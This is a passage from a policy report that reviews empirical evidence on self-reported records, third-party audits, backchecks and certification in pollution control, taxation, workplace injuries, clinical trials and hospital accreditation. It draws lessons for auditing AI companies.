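The agency audited many of the same firms again the next year, also by lottery. It found violations at 41% of firms that had not been audited the year before. The rate was about 12 percentage points lower for firms that had done a self-audit and 28 points lower for those that had received a visit. Filling in the form evidently taught firms something or made them nervous, so self-kept records may improve conduct even when they are poor evidence of it. Some of the improvement may instead reflect firms learning which answers to avoid, though the overall effect of an earlier audit stayed about the same when Telle controlled for the type of follow-up audit.

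Warning firms about upcoming audits had no detectable effect on violations. Before the first audits, the agency sent a random selection of importers a letter saying that it would carry out more checks and could report serious violations to the police. It later found violations at 41% of the firms that got the letter and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telle suggests that Norwegian firms expected a warning before any real penalty, so they could safely put off complying until they were caught. An AI company might make the same calculation if it expects regulators to be lenient about a first violation.

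### Tax returns in Denmark

A tax authority can compare people's own reports of their income with reports from third parties. Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the authority, while a self-employed plumber reports most of his own income. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest.

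The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Total evasion was small, around 2.8% by Telle's account, because third parties report most income in Denmark. The results suggest fairly clearly that many Danes who seemed unwilling to cheat were unable to, because the tax authority already had the figures.

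The Danish result concerns what happens when a tax authority has what this report calls independently sourced data, though people sometimes cite the study in favour of third-party audits. An employer who sends in a wage figure made the payment and has its own record of it. The employer doesn't examine the employee's tax return or give an opinion on whether it is honest. The study therefore provides no evidence about a professional who reads a taxpayer's own records and signs a statement about them.

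Telle moves from third-party reporting to third-party auditing when he suggests, citing Kleven and colleagues, that environmental agencies could make firms hire a consultant to carry out or approve their self-audits. Gujarat already had a similar system, with the results that Duflo and colleagues found. Another of his suggestions, collecting matching information from other firms in the supply chain, is much closer to the Danish evidence. For an AI company, the equivalent of the employer's wage report would be a cloud provider's record of when a test ran, sent straight to the regulator.

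The authority chose whom to audit at random, but whether someone had an employer was not random, so people who report their own income may differ from employees in other ways, such as how complicated their finances are or how they feel about tax. The audits were also less likely to find cash that left no trace, and if an employer reported a false figure, an auditor who compared the return with it would find that the two matched.

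*Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*, a study of randomly assigned on-site audits among 2,462 Norwegian firms, found evidence that employers and workers evade tax together. If both gain from under-reporting a wage, the employer's report no longer constrains the worker. A data source therefore needs independent interests as well as its own records. Evidence from a cloud provider that has invested in an AI developer, or earns much of its revenue from one, would be less convincing than evidence from a provider with nothing at stake.

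In the year after the audits, the Danish authority also sent some people letters threatening a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. The letters increased the income people reported, but Telle describes the effects as surprisingly small.

### A deliberately insecure web shop

In Gujarat and Norway, researchers had to measure again to find the true values. Security researchers can avoid this by building the faults themselves. Online shops that accept payment cards must follow the card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS), and many use a commercial scanning service that probes the website from outside and certifies it if it passes. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built a test shop called BuggyCart, in which they could switch weaknesses on and off. They used it to test six scanning services, priced from $250 to $2,995 a year.

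Most of the services certified the shop despite serious faults in its server settings and in the encryption that protects customers' card details. Under the industry's own guidelines for scanners, the shop should have failed. Rahaman and colleagues write in their abstract that none of the six services fully complied with those guidelines, but in their list of contributions they write that five did not comply. Either way, a shop owner who picked a service at random would probably have picked one that passed websites it should have failed.

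The great advantage of planting a fault is that researchers know what was true on the day of the test, but the method is less good at explaining why a fault was missed. A false pass can come from a failure at either of DeAngelo's two steps: a service's software may be too weak to detect the fault, or the service may detect it and pass the site anyway to keep the customer. To learn more about the first possibility, Rahaman and colleagues also tested whether four general-purpose scanners, two commercial and two open-source, could detect web application weaknesses that the payment card scanners had missed.

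They then wrote a lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real online shops. It found that 86% had at least one violation serious enough to disqualify them. This figure counts shops rather than certificates, and some of the shops may never have had a passing scan, so it isn't a rate of false clean reports. It does show that the faults in BuggyCart were not unusual. The scanner could find them from outside without the shops' help, so a certifier that wanted to find them could have done so too.

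This study was not randomised, and six services are too few to show whether more expensive ones scan better. But the method would suit AI audits well. With management's agreement, a company could remove one approval from a set of release records, or swap in scores from an earlier version of a model, and see whether the auditor noticed. Such a test would cost very little compared with the audit. The auditor would have to know that tests could happen but not when, as with the backchecks in Gujarat.

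### Who pays, who measures, how often and how closely

The studies changed different parts of the arrangement, and some changed several at once.

| | Gujarat | Norway | Denmark | Payment cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the examiner | Varied: the plant or a central fund | The firm pays for the agency's audit | The state | The shop |
| Who chooses the examiner | Varied: the plant or a lottery | The agency | The state | The shop |
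| Who measures | A private auditor in both groups | Varied: the firm or a civil servant | Differed by type of income, but not at random | The scanning service |
| How often someone checks | Varied: a 20% chance of a backcheck, or none expected | Varied: an audit in the previous year, a letter, or neither | Varied: an audit or none, then letters | Not varied |
| How closely | Same measurements required, but the higher fee covered their cost | Same form, with or without a visit | Thorough audits | Six services at different prices |

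Who chooses an auditor may matter more than who pays. Norwegian importers had to pay for the agency's audits, and the visits still found far more violations than self-audits did. The importers could not choose the official, negotiate the fee or hire someone else the following year. In Gujarat, payment and choice changed together, so the experiment can't show which had the larger effect. It would therefore be worth trying a law that lets AI companies pay for audits but has someone else select the auditor. Such a law would also be easier to set up than a public fund.

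Replacing the judged party's own account with information from someone else made a large difference in Norway, and the Danish pattern suggests an effect in the same direction. In Gujarat, an outsider had taken the readings all along, but they were false until that outsider had a reason to report them accurately.

Letters announcing more audits had no visible effect in Norway and a small one in Denmark, but a package that included a 20% chance of a backcheck transformed auditors' reports in Gujarat. One likely reason for the difference is that the letters only raised the prospect of audits, while auditors in Gujarat saw backchecks happen and, in the second year, lost money if they did badly. Another is that the backchecks targeted the auditors, a few dozen firms that each handled many plants, so a single visit could influence many reports. Regulators with little money for inspections might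 get more from rechecking a few AI audits each year than from inspecting the same number of companies themselves.

The effect of a checker's closeness to what is being checked is the hardest to isolate. Both kinds of Norwegian audit used the same form, so the in-person audits found more violations because an official was in the room and could ask a follow-up question or look at a product. But most of the payment card scanners passed a shop with serious faults, even though they had direct access to its website and could probe it as they liked.

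## What appears when self-kept records are checked against other data

The experiments in India, Norway and Denmark needed a regulator or tax authority willing to change its procedures. More often, researchers can't change the procedures, so they compare an organisation's records with data it didn't control, or with more detailed data than it usually hands over. These comparisons show how reliable self-kept records are in ordinary use, and some cover thousands of organisations, but they can't show what a different audit system would achieve.

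### Injuries missing from employers' reports

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers to report the work injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Employers are supposed to answer from injury logs they keep themselves. In Washington State, researchers can compare the reports with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages. An injured worker and a doctor start the claim, and the state always notifies the employer.

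Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Unreported Workers' Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries*, matched compensation claims with employers' survey reports for 2003 to 2011. They estimated that employers had reported 70% of the claims they should have. Of the injuries that employers did report, 96% also appeared in the compensation data. An auditor who only checked entries in the employers' reports would therefore have found few errors, even though an estimated 30% of the claims that should have been reported were missing.

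Workplaces with at least 1,000 workers reported 86% of claims, compared with 63% at those with fewer than 50. But size didn't help in every industry. Among workplaces with at least 250 workers, construction firms left out claims about twice as often as manufacturers.

The 30% figure depends heavily on which claims count as reportable. Wuellner and colleagues excluded about 12,000 claims because the time off work, or the state's notice of it, came after the survey year ended. Employers had reported few of these, so including them would raise the missing share from about 34% to about 42%, before weighting for the survey's design. Earlier studies that matched individual injuries found that the survey missed 25% to 78% of compensation cases. Those that compared totals found a shortfall of 3% to 16%, but totals can be similar even when the two sources contain different injuries.

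Rappin, Wuellner and colleagues (2014), in *SOII Undercount Research*, telephoned 103 Washington employers about 171 specific cases to learn why claims were missing. Mistakes in the log or survey response accounted for 60% of the cases. Some employers thought an injury counted only if the worker received compensation for lost wages, which in Washington starts after a three-day wait. Others made a data entry error, or had kept no log and forgot the injury. In over a third of cases, the employer said the injury wasn't reportable, for instance because it wasn't work-related.

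If those employers were right and the cases were typical, the true share of missing injuries would be closer to 20% than 30%. But that estimate again relies on the employers' own account, and few people would tell a state agency's interviewer that they had hidden an injury. Earlier interviews in Washington found that claims were more likely to go unreported where the record-keeper's job evaluation depended on injury rates, which confusion alone does not easily explain.

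Since September 2015, Michigan employers have had to tell the state's safety agency within 24 hours about most work injuries that put someone in hospital. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, compared these reports with records from the state's 134 hospitals for 2016 to 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 (44%) of the 2,887 workers found in the two sources combined.

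The 44% figure is probably too high, because it leaves out workers who appear in neither source. Hospitals had recorded 2,238 workers, and employers had reported only 611 of those (27%). Hospitals had missed 649 workers whom employers did report. If each source misses cases independently of the other, the true total would be about 4,600, with about half in the hospital records and about a quarter in the employers' reports. The outside data were clearly better, but they were still far from a complete count.

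Because of the missing reports, some hazards probably went unfixed. State inspectors visited 465 workplaces where an injury had led to a hospital stay, including some they knew about only from the hospitals. At 53% of the workplaces they visited, the employer had not yet fixed the hazard.

Both sources are also incomplete in states other than Washington and Michigan. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites an estimate that, across six states, the federal survey missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries, the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 appeared in neither.

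### What monitors correct in clinical trials

A clinical trial form has a space for nearly every measurement the protocol requires, so a missing reading is easy to notice. Monitors have traditionally spent much of their time on source data verification, which means checking reported figures against the original records. On-site monitoring that consists mainly of this checking can use up to a quarter of a trial's budget.

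Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, measured how much trial data changes when monitors verify it against the original records. They used the electronic records of 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors and attributed a correction to verification if it followed a monitor's query or came soon after a monitor's check. In the median trial, verification changed 1.1% of the data points. All checks together, including automatic ones, changed 3.7%.

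Few of these changes seem to affect a trial's conclusions. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, compared data from a trial of 533 patients before and after monitors verified all of it. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, most of the errors were random copying mistakes that didn't differ systematically between the treatment groups, so they added noise but didn't favour either treatment. Correcting them left the main conclusions unchanged and affected one secondary analysis. Complete verification still missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

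Omissions are a more serious problem. Some patients have no side effects, so a form that lists none looks normal. Sheetz and colleagues found that hospitals added 7.5% of all side effects and other adverse events to the record within a day of a monitor's check, and 11.8% within a week. For serious events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Hospitals would have added some of these events anyway, for example when a laboratory result came back late, so the percentages are closer to an upper limit on what monitors found. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* shows the same weakness in another cancer trial. Reviewers found errors in only 0.47% of the key data points, but 30 of the 36 errors concerned the reporting of serious adverse events. The average error rate can therefore be very low even when most of the errors are in the data that matter most for safety.

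Sheetz and colleagues conclude that source data verification has a negligible effect on data quality and should no longer be the main method of control. Nearly all of them worked for drug companies or for the supplier of the trial database, and the drug companies would save money by doing less verification. Their data support the conclusion for routine copying errors. But they could not separate important data points from trivial ones, and hospitals may have copied data carefully because they knew a monitor would come. Unlike some other researchers, they didn't randomly assign sites to more or less monitoring.

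A low correction rate is also weak evidence that the original records are true, since an invented reading will match its source if it was copied correctly. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a 2024 review, criticises the common assumption that data verified against the source are correct. It found no absolute measure of verification accuracy in the literature. The 1.1% is therefore only the share of data that monitors changed, and the share of errors they caught is unknown.

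### Summaries and individual patient data

Medical journals usually receive a trial's results as averages and percentages. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined how much more false data he could find when he also had the spreadsheet with a row for each patient. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). He judged 40 of the 153 to be fatally flawed and called them "zombie" trials.

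The comparison exaggerates the effect of the spreadsheets, because the two groups differed from the start. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for a spreadsheet only when he was already suspicious. After that, the journal asked for one with every trial submitted from seven countries, including China, Egypt and South Korea.

It is fairer to compare trials from the same country before and after the policy change. Carlisle had spreadsheets for 8 of 47 Chinese trials before the change and 48 of 49 after it, and the share in which he found false data rose from about 9% to about 45%. For South Korean trials, the share rose from 3% to 19%. If the true share in Chinese submissions stayed the same, the old method detected at most about 20% of the trials with false data. Some of the rise may have occurred because Carlisle looked harder once he began to find problems, but that is unlikely to explain a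 fivefold increase.

The spreadsheets helped because invented data often contain patterns that averages hide. In one, the same sequence of numbers recurred down several columns, and the authors said an uncredited medical student had made the data up. In another, Carlisle found copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. Three trials from the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight altered. Carlisle could occasionally identify a false trial from the summary alone, as when 32 reported counts were all even. But a standard statistical test of the summary figures missed 84% of the trials in which he found false data.

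He also missed problems. He edited one fatally flawed paper through several revisions before noticing the repeated numbers, and the journal published another before asking for the spreadsheet. His 44% may therefore be too low for the trials he examined. It may also be too high, because he judged the trials alone, knew who the authors were, and trusted people less if they had submitted a bad trial before.

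A spreadsheet of patient data is still a self-kept record, because it comes from the same authors as the summary. Carlisle's result is therefore about how much detail an examiner sees, and provides no evidence about independently sourced data. For an AI company's safety test, the equivalent would be every question, answer and score, with the time of each run. An auditor who receives only the average score is like a journal editor who sees only a summary table.

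### Inspection findings that didn't reach the journals

Government inspectors can go further than an editor and compare trial data with hospital charts. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015), journalism professor Charles Seife used FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 to link 57 published trials to inspections that had ended in the agency's most serious category, official action. The FDA had cited researchers for false information in 22 of the trials, inadequate or inaccurate records in 35, and departures from the trial's protocol in 42. Many trials had several problems.

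These trials produced 78 journal articles, and only three mentioned what the inspectors had found. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that mentioned the findings. For 59 of the articles, the FDA had finished its inspection at least six months before publication, so there was often time to include them.

In one chemotherapy trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but none of the trial's articles mentions the fraud or the death. In a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, 8 of the 16 sites the FDA inspected received the worst rating, and the agency considered the whole study unreliable. The published article doesn't mention this either.

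False data from a single site can also change a trial's result, which scattered copying errors rarely do. A large trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, reported that the drug reduced deaths. The reduction was no longer statistically significant without the data from one Chinese site that had apparently altered patient records. It became significant again when analysts also removed 23 other suspect sites, so the drug may well reduce deaths. But journal readers had no way of knowing that the result had needed checking.

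Seife acknowledges that his 4% isn't an estimate for clinical trials in general. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101, and he could tie specific violations to only 57 published trials. He also saw only the worst inspections. Some authors may have quietly dropped the bad data, which would protect the result but leave readers uninformed.

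The FDA withholds the names of affected trials because it treats them as confidential commercial information. Inspectors can therefore be good at detecting false records while outsiders continue to rely on them. Outsiders may face a similar problem under Illinois's AI law, which lets developers redact the audit reports they publish.

### Companies that report themselves

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, firms that disclose their own violations and promise to keep policing themselves can have penalties reduced or waived, so a firm that discloses may be unusually honest or may just want a smaller fine. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that did this later improved their regulatory compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these firms, and the improvement suggests that this trust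 was deserved.

Firms differed widely around this average. In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic pollution fell at facilities that had promised to police themselves. The evidence was strong at facilities with clean compliance records, but there was none at those with a history of problems. A voluntary disclosure was therefore informative mainly about firms that regulators already had reason to trust.

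The study can't establish that disclosing a violation made firms behave better, because managers who were already planning improvements may have been more willing to come forward. Fewer inspections would also tend to produce fewer recorded violations, so the fall in pollution is stronger evidence than the improvement in compliance. Short's related research on hundreds of industrial facilities, described in *Stanford Social Innovation Review's Virtue or Else*, concludes that regulators make such promises more meaningful by watching firms than by warning them. The warning letters in Telle's Norwegian study had no detectable effect.

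The result is still encouraging for self-kept records. A regulator that treated every self-reported violation as a sign of a bad company would punish some of the firms most likely to improve. AI companies occasionally disclose their own lapses, and the result suggests that such an admission should count in a company's favour when outsiders can also see that its earlier record was good.

### Error, omission and fabrication

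These studies often count different kinds of faults in a single number. An honest error is a wrong entry that the writer believed was correct, such as one with two swapped digits. An omission leaves out something that happened, because someone misunderstood the rules or wanted to hide it. Fabrication means inventing a record or deliberately altering a true one. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* quotes the US Office of Research Integrity's definition of misconduct, which covers fabrication but excludes unintended error.

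| Fault | Check most likely to reveal it | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | Compare the reported figure with the original | A mistake in the original |
| Omission | Start from someone else's list of events and look for each one in the organisation's record | Events missing from both |
| Fabrication | Search detailed data for unnatural patterns, or look for outside evidence that the event took place | Careful inventions that nobody else's records contradict |

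None of these checks is enough to show intent. An injury missing from a log looks the same whether a clerk forgot it or a manager told the clerk to leave it out. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025), which examines the statistics of spine surgery trials, likewise argues that statistical tests can show that something is wrong with published data, but only an investigation can determine why. An investigator can interview staff, read messages and ask for earlier versions of a file.

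The TRACT checklist paper describes 26% of the trials in Carlisle's study as "entirely fabricated", but Carlisle's category was broader. It included trials that he thought incompetence had ruined, and his "false data" included incorrect calculations. The 26% also applies only to trials for which he had spreadsheets, many of which he had requested because he was suspicious.

A false test score is equally misleading whether it came from a typing mistake or a lie, so intent matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a record. Intent matters a great deal for predicting whether the next record will be accurate. Better training can fix a misunderstanding, but a company that invented one result has probably thought about how to pass the next check.

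### Why the rates don't transfer to AI companies

Each of these studies counts something different, so a figure such as the 30% of injuries missing in Washington can't be compared with the others, let alone applied to AI safety tests. Carlisle's median spreadsheet, for example, had 4,559 cells. If monitors changed 1.1% of them, they would correct about 50 entries, so a trial could have a very low error rate per data point and still contain dozens of mistakes.

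AI companies also keep records differently from hospitals. Software can log a model's test scores automatically, which should nearly eliminate the copying errors that trial monitors spend their time on. Errors might therefore be much rarer than in a hospital, but each could do much more damage. A mistake in the scoring program could distort thousands of results in the same direction, whereas typing errors tend to cancel out.

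The injury studies were possible because injured workers have a reason to see a doctor and claim lost wages, which creates records the employer doesn't control. Nobody files a claim when an AI company skips a safety test. Without outside records to compare against, researchers would find few omissions and might wrongly conclude that AI companies' records were more complete than those of Michigan employers.

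AI companies also work with looser definitions. Washington employers misunderstood a simple rule about counting days off work, whereas AI companies have to decide whether a new version of a model is different enough to need fresh testing. Honest disagreement about this could produce a high rate of apparent omissions. AI companies also have more at stake in a favourable result than a clerk who fills in a government survey, which could raise the rate of deliberate omissions, though they can also afford better record-keepers.

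There are also very few leading AI companies, and an average from thousands of employers is less useful for predicting what one company will do than for predicting the next thousand. In Washington, the share of claims reported ranged from 48% in information and financial firms to 84% in state government, and one AI company could easily fall outside that range. To measure the rate for AI, researchers would need to repeat the Washington method, for example by taking a cloud provider's or large customer's list of the model versions it had received and looking for each one in the developer's test log.

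## How certified and audited organisations perform

The studies that compared employers' injury reports with insurance claims and hospital records tested whether the reports were complete. A customer or regulator looking at a certificate has the broader question of whether certified organisations behave better than uncertified ones.

If certified firms are safer than others, safe firms may be more likely to apply (a selection effect), or the work of earning and keeping the certificate may make firms safer (a treatment effect). A customer choosing between suppliers benefits either way, but a government that makes certification compulsory gets only the treatment effect, because careless firms must then apply too. From 2028, Illinois law will require a yearly audit of every large AI developer it covers, so outsiders will learn little from the fact that one of them has been audited.

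### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required a management system but set no limit on bad results. A factory with many injuries could keep its certificate if its procedures met the standard.

The best evidence in favour of such certificates comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). They combined certifiers' client records for 1995 to 2016 with injury figures for individual American workplaces. Workplaces that went on to get certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, so there was a selection effect. To estimate the effect of certification itself, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek a certificate,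 judging by their recorded characteristics, and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. If a certified factory went from 10 injuries a year to 7 while its match went from 10 to 9, the estimated effect would be two fewer injuries a year, not three.

Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. They conclude that the certificate is a credible sign of better average safety.

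Certifiers have publicised the study, sometimes overstating its findings. BSI claims in its marketing brochure *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* that the research could "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard. It reports in the same brochure that the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces. Matching also can't account for differences that nobody recorded. For example, a new factory manager might tighten safety and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the resulting improvement would look like an effect of certification.

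Another weakness is that the best evidence for certification depends partly on self-kept records. The injury figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which employers answer from their own logs. The survey missed an estimated 30% of reportable claims in Washington State. If certification taught firms to keep better logs, they would record more of their injuries, and the true benefit would be larger than 20%. But if managers set injury targets as part of the new system, record-keepers might leave more injuries out, and the true benefit would be smaller.

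A Danish study used an insurance register instead and got a less favourable result. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't, between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents than the matched workplaces. Three years after certification, the difference was nearly the same, at 15%. Reportable accidents overall didn't fall either.

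Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply, or workplaces may have improved while preparing for the first audit. In the second case the standard did some good, but a comparison that starts two years before the certificate date would miss that benefit.

The Danish estimates are imprecise, but they probably still rule out an effect as large as the American one. A rough calculation from their margins of error, treating the before and after figures as independent, allows a further fall of up to about 17%. Danish workplaces may also have had less to gain if they were already following stricter rules than American ones.

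The two studies agree on selection, which is the more useful result for a customer. Even so, a 14% lower risk is modest. If uncertified workplaces had 100 severe accidents, an equal number of certified workplaces would have about 86, and many certified workplaces would be more dangerous than the average uncertified one.

The firms that seek certification can also be the less safe ones. Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee for these standards, mentions two smaller Spanish studies in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certifier LRQA. In those studies, firms that sought certification had worse accident rates than those that didn't. A firm may apply because customers or insurers are worried about its record. An outsider therefore needs to know why firms in a particular market seek a certificate before treating it as a good sign.

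Other research is similarly divided. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 American listed manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profits all improved after certification by more than would be expected without it. The gains were larger at firms with complex operations and closely linked stages. But a listed company may have certified only some of its factories, so company-wide figures only roughly measure what happened at those sites. *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, a 2024 review, divides the literature on safety management standards into two groups of similar size, one reporting better performance and the other finding that certification doesn't guarantee it.

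### Certified plants that don't follow the standard

One reason for the mixed results may be that certified firms vary widely in how well they follow the standard after the audit. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, studied plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of these safety standards. They argue that firms seeking a certificate for the sake of their reputation may not carry out its requirements well enough to get results. They call this gap between certification and practice "decoupling".

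In a comparison of certified and uncertified plants, the certified plants as a group did not have significantly better environmental performance. Only those that had implemented the standard well did better. The quality of implementation was therefore more informative than the certificate, but outsiders can usually see only the certificate.

Careful implementation may not have caused the better performance. A well-run plant is likely to follow a standard closely and also to maintain its filters, train its staff and fix leaks for other reasons, so selection is still a problem when researchers compare certified plants with one another. For someone deciding whether to trust a certificate, the main result is that some certified plants were no cleaner than plants that had never applied, whatever the cause.

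Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, used a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces. They found a small group of certified workplaces that reported plenty of activity on procedures but little on specific measures to prevent injuries, which they consider a possible sign of window dressing. The survey probably understates the problem because the workplaces described their own efforts, and a manager who had obtained a certificate for show would have little reason to admit it.

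Decoupling is compatible with the 20% fall in injuries that Viswanathan and colleagues found. Suppose half of certified workplaces follow the standard properly and cut their injuries by 40%, while the other half file the paperwork and change nothing. If the two halves started with the same number of injuries, the average reduction is 20%. A large buyer with hundreds of certified suppliers would see roughly that average across them. A buyer that depends on one supplier would see either a 40% reduction or none, and the certificate would look the same in both cases. Governments and customers are in the second position with AI because they rely on a handful of developers.

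An AI company could decouple its AI risk management system from its release decisions in much the same way. It could hold review meetings on schedule and keep its risk register up to date, while the staff who decide on releases never open the register. An auditor could check for this by choosing a few past releases and asking which decisions changed because of a risk assessment. If staff couldn't name one, the assessments might have found nothing that called for a change, or the system might exist mainly for the auditor.

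### State inspectors recheck accredited hospitals

Comparisons of accident rates can show whether certified organisations do better on average, but not what their examiners missed. American hospitals provide much better evidence of what examiners miss, because for decades the government has sent its own inspectors to a sample of hospitals soon after a private examiner's visit.

A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet conditions on matters such as nursing, infection control and fire safety. It can have a state agency inspect it or pay a government-approved private accreditor to do so. In fiscal year 2021, 82% of hospitals took part in Medicare through accreditation, most of them through the Joint Commission. The accreditor's staff visit the hospital, watch care being given, and review patient records and staff qualifications.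 Accreditation lasts up to three years.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, traditionally checked accreditors through validation surveys, a form of what this report calls a backcheck. State inspectors fully inspected a hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then compared the two sets of findings and counted a serious deficiency as missed if the state found it and the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable.

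CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the results for fiscal year 2019, the last full year before the pandemic interrupted the surveys. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 48 of 99 hospitals, and at 42 of those 48, accreditors had missed at least one serious deficiency. The results for other kinds of facility were similar.

| Fiscal year 2019 | Facilities rechecked | With serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed at least one | CMS's "disparity rate" | Share of deficient facilities with a miss |
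|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Small rural ("critical access") hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |

CMS's official measure, the disparity rate, is the share of facilities rechecked by the state where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency. The rechecked facilities include those with no serious deficiencies. Home health agencies have the lowest rate, at 8%, although their accreditors missed something at seven of the eight agencies with serious deficiencies. The rate is low mostly because few agencies had serious deficiencies, partly because care at home involves no building to inspect. *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, warned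 that the disparity rate could hide poor detection. At that time, a rate of 20% was supposed to trigger a review of the accreditor. Under that rule, hospice accreditors as a group would have avoided review in 2019 with a rate of 19%, even though they missed something at every hospice with serious deficiencies.

The last column, by contrast, makes accreditors look worse than they were. CMS counts a hospital as a miss even if the accreditor found four of its five serious deficiencies. All five psychiatric hospitals that the states rechecked in early fiscal 2020 counted as misses, though some of the Joint Commission's findings at each one matched the states'.

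Counting individual deficiencies avoids both problems. GAO did this for 500 Joint Commission-accredited hospitals that state inspectors rechecked between fiscal years 2000 and 2002. The inspectors found 241 serious deficiencies. If the inspectors were right, the Joint Commission had missed 167 of them (69%). For 2019, CMS provides counts for the deficiency types that states cited most often.

| Serious deficiencies missed at hospitals | 2000–2002 (Joint Commission only) | 2019 (all accreditors) |
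|---|---|---|
| Physical environment, including fire safety | 87 of 107 (81%) | 24 of 53 (45%) |
| Infection control | 9 of 15 (60%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Patients' rights | 9 of 10 (90%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Governing body | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

Accreditors seem to have become much better at finding faults in buildings. In the other three categories together, they missed 61% of faults in both periods, with no sign of progress over nearly two decades. The numbers are small, though, and CMS may not have matched findings in exactly the same way each time.

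#### How good a yardstick the states are

The Joint Commission objected to GAO's conclusions. It argued that conditions can change between two visits, that it had been phasing in new requirements, and that state inspectors interpret the rules differently and have their own biases. It also complained that GAO gave it too little credit for deficiencies it had found and hospitals had fixed before state inspectors arrived.

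CMS considered whether each deficiency was likely to have existed when the accreditor visited, and met the Joint Commission to discuss disputed cases, which weakens the first objection. Some deficiencies were very unlikely to be new. At an Alabama hospital in 2000, the state found exits without emergency lighting, and fire alarms and extinguishers that nobody had inspected that year as required, all of which the Joint Commission had missed.

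The complaint about state inspectors is more serious. Inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of the hospitals they rechecked, while those in Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10%, and Louisiana's found none. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states, so either some inspectors missed a lot or others were too strict. If some missed a lot, accreditors' true detection rate could be lower than 31%, because the figures leave out deficiencies that both examiners overlooked. But the figures also leave out deficiencies that accreditors found and the state missed, and counting those would raise the rate.

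GAO points out that the 241 deficiencies were only 2% of the roughly 11,000 conditions that the states checked. An accreditor that approved everything would therefore have been right 98% of the time. A patient needs to know how much the accreditor's approval lowers the chance of a serious problem. The states found a serious problem at 31% of the 500 hospitals, and at 26% or more of those where the Joint Commission had identified none. The approval was about as uninformative as a clean pollution reading from a client-chosen auditor in Gujarat, although nobody has suggested that the accreditors invented their findings.

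#### Why accreditors miss things

The method of inspection partly explains the fire safety failures. State agencies generally inspected compliance with the fire code separately, while the Joint Commission relied on the hospital's own assessment, a tour of the building and whatever its inspectors noticed during the rest of the visit. A hospital that didn't know its sprinklers were overdue for inspection couldn't report this in a self-assessment, and a doctor or nurse on the inspection team might not think to ask. Although the Joint Commission visited the hospital, it was partly attesting to a self-kept record of fire safety.

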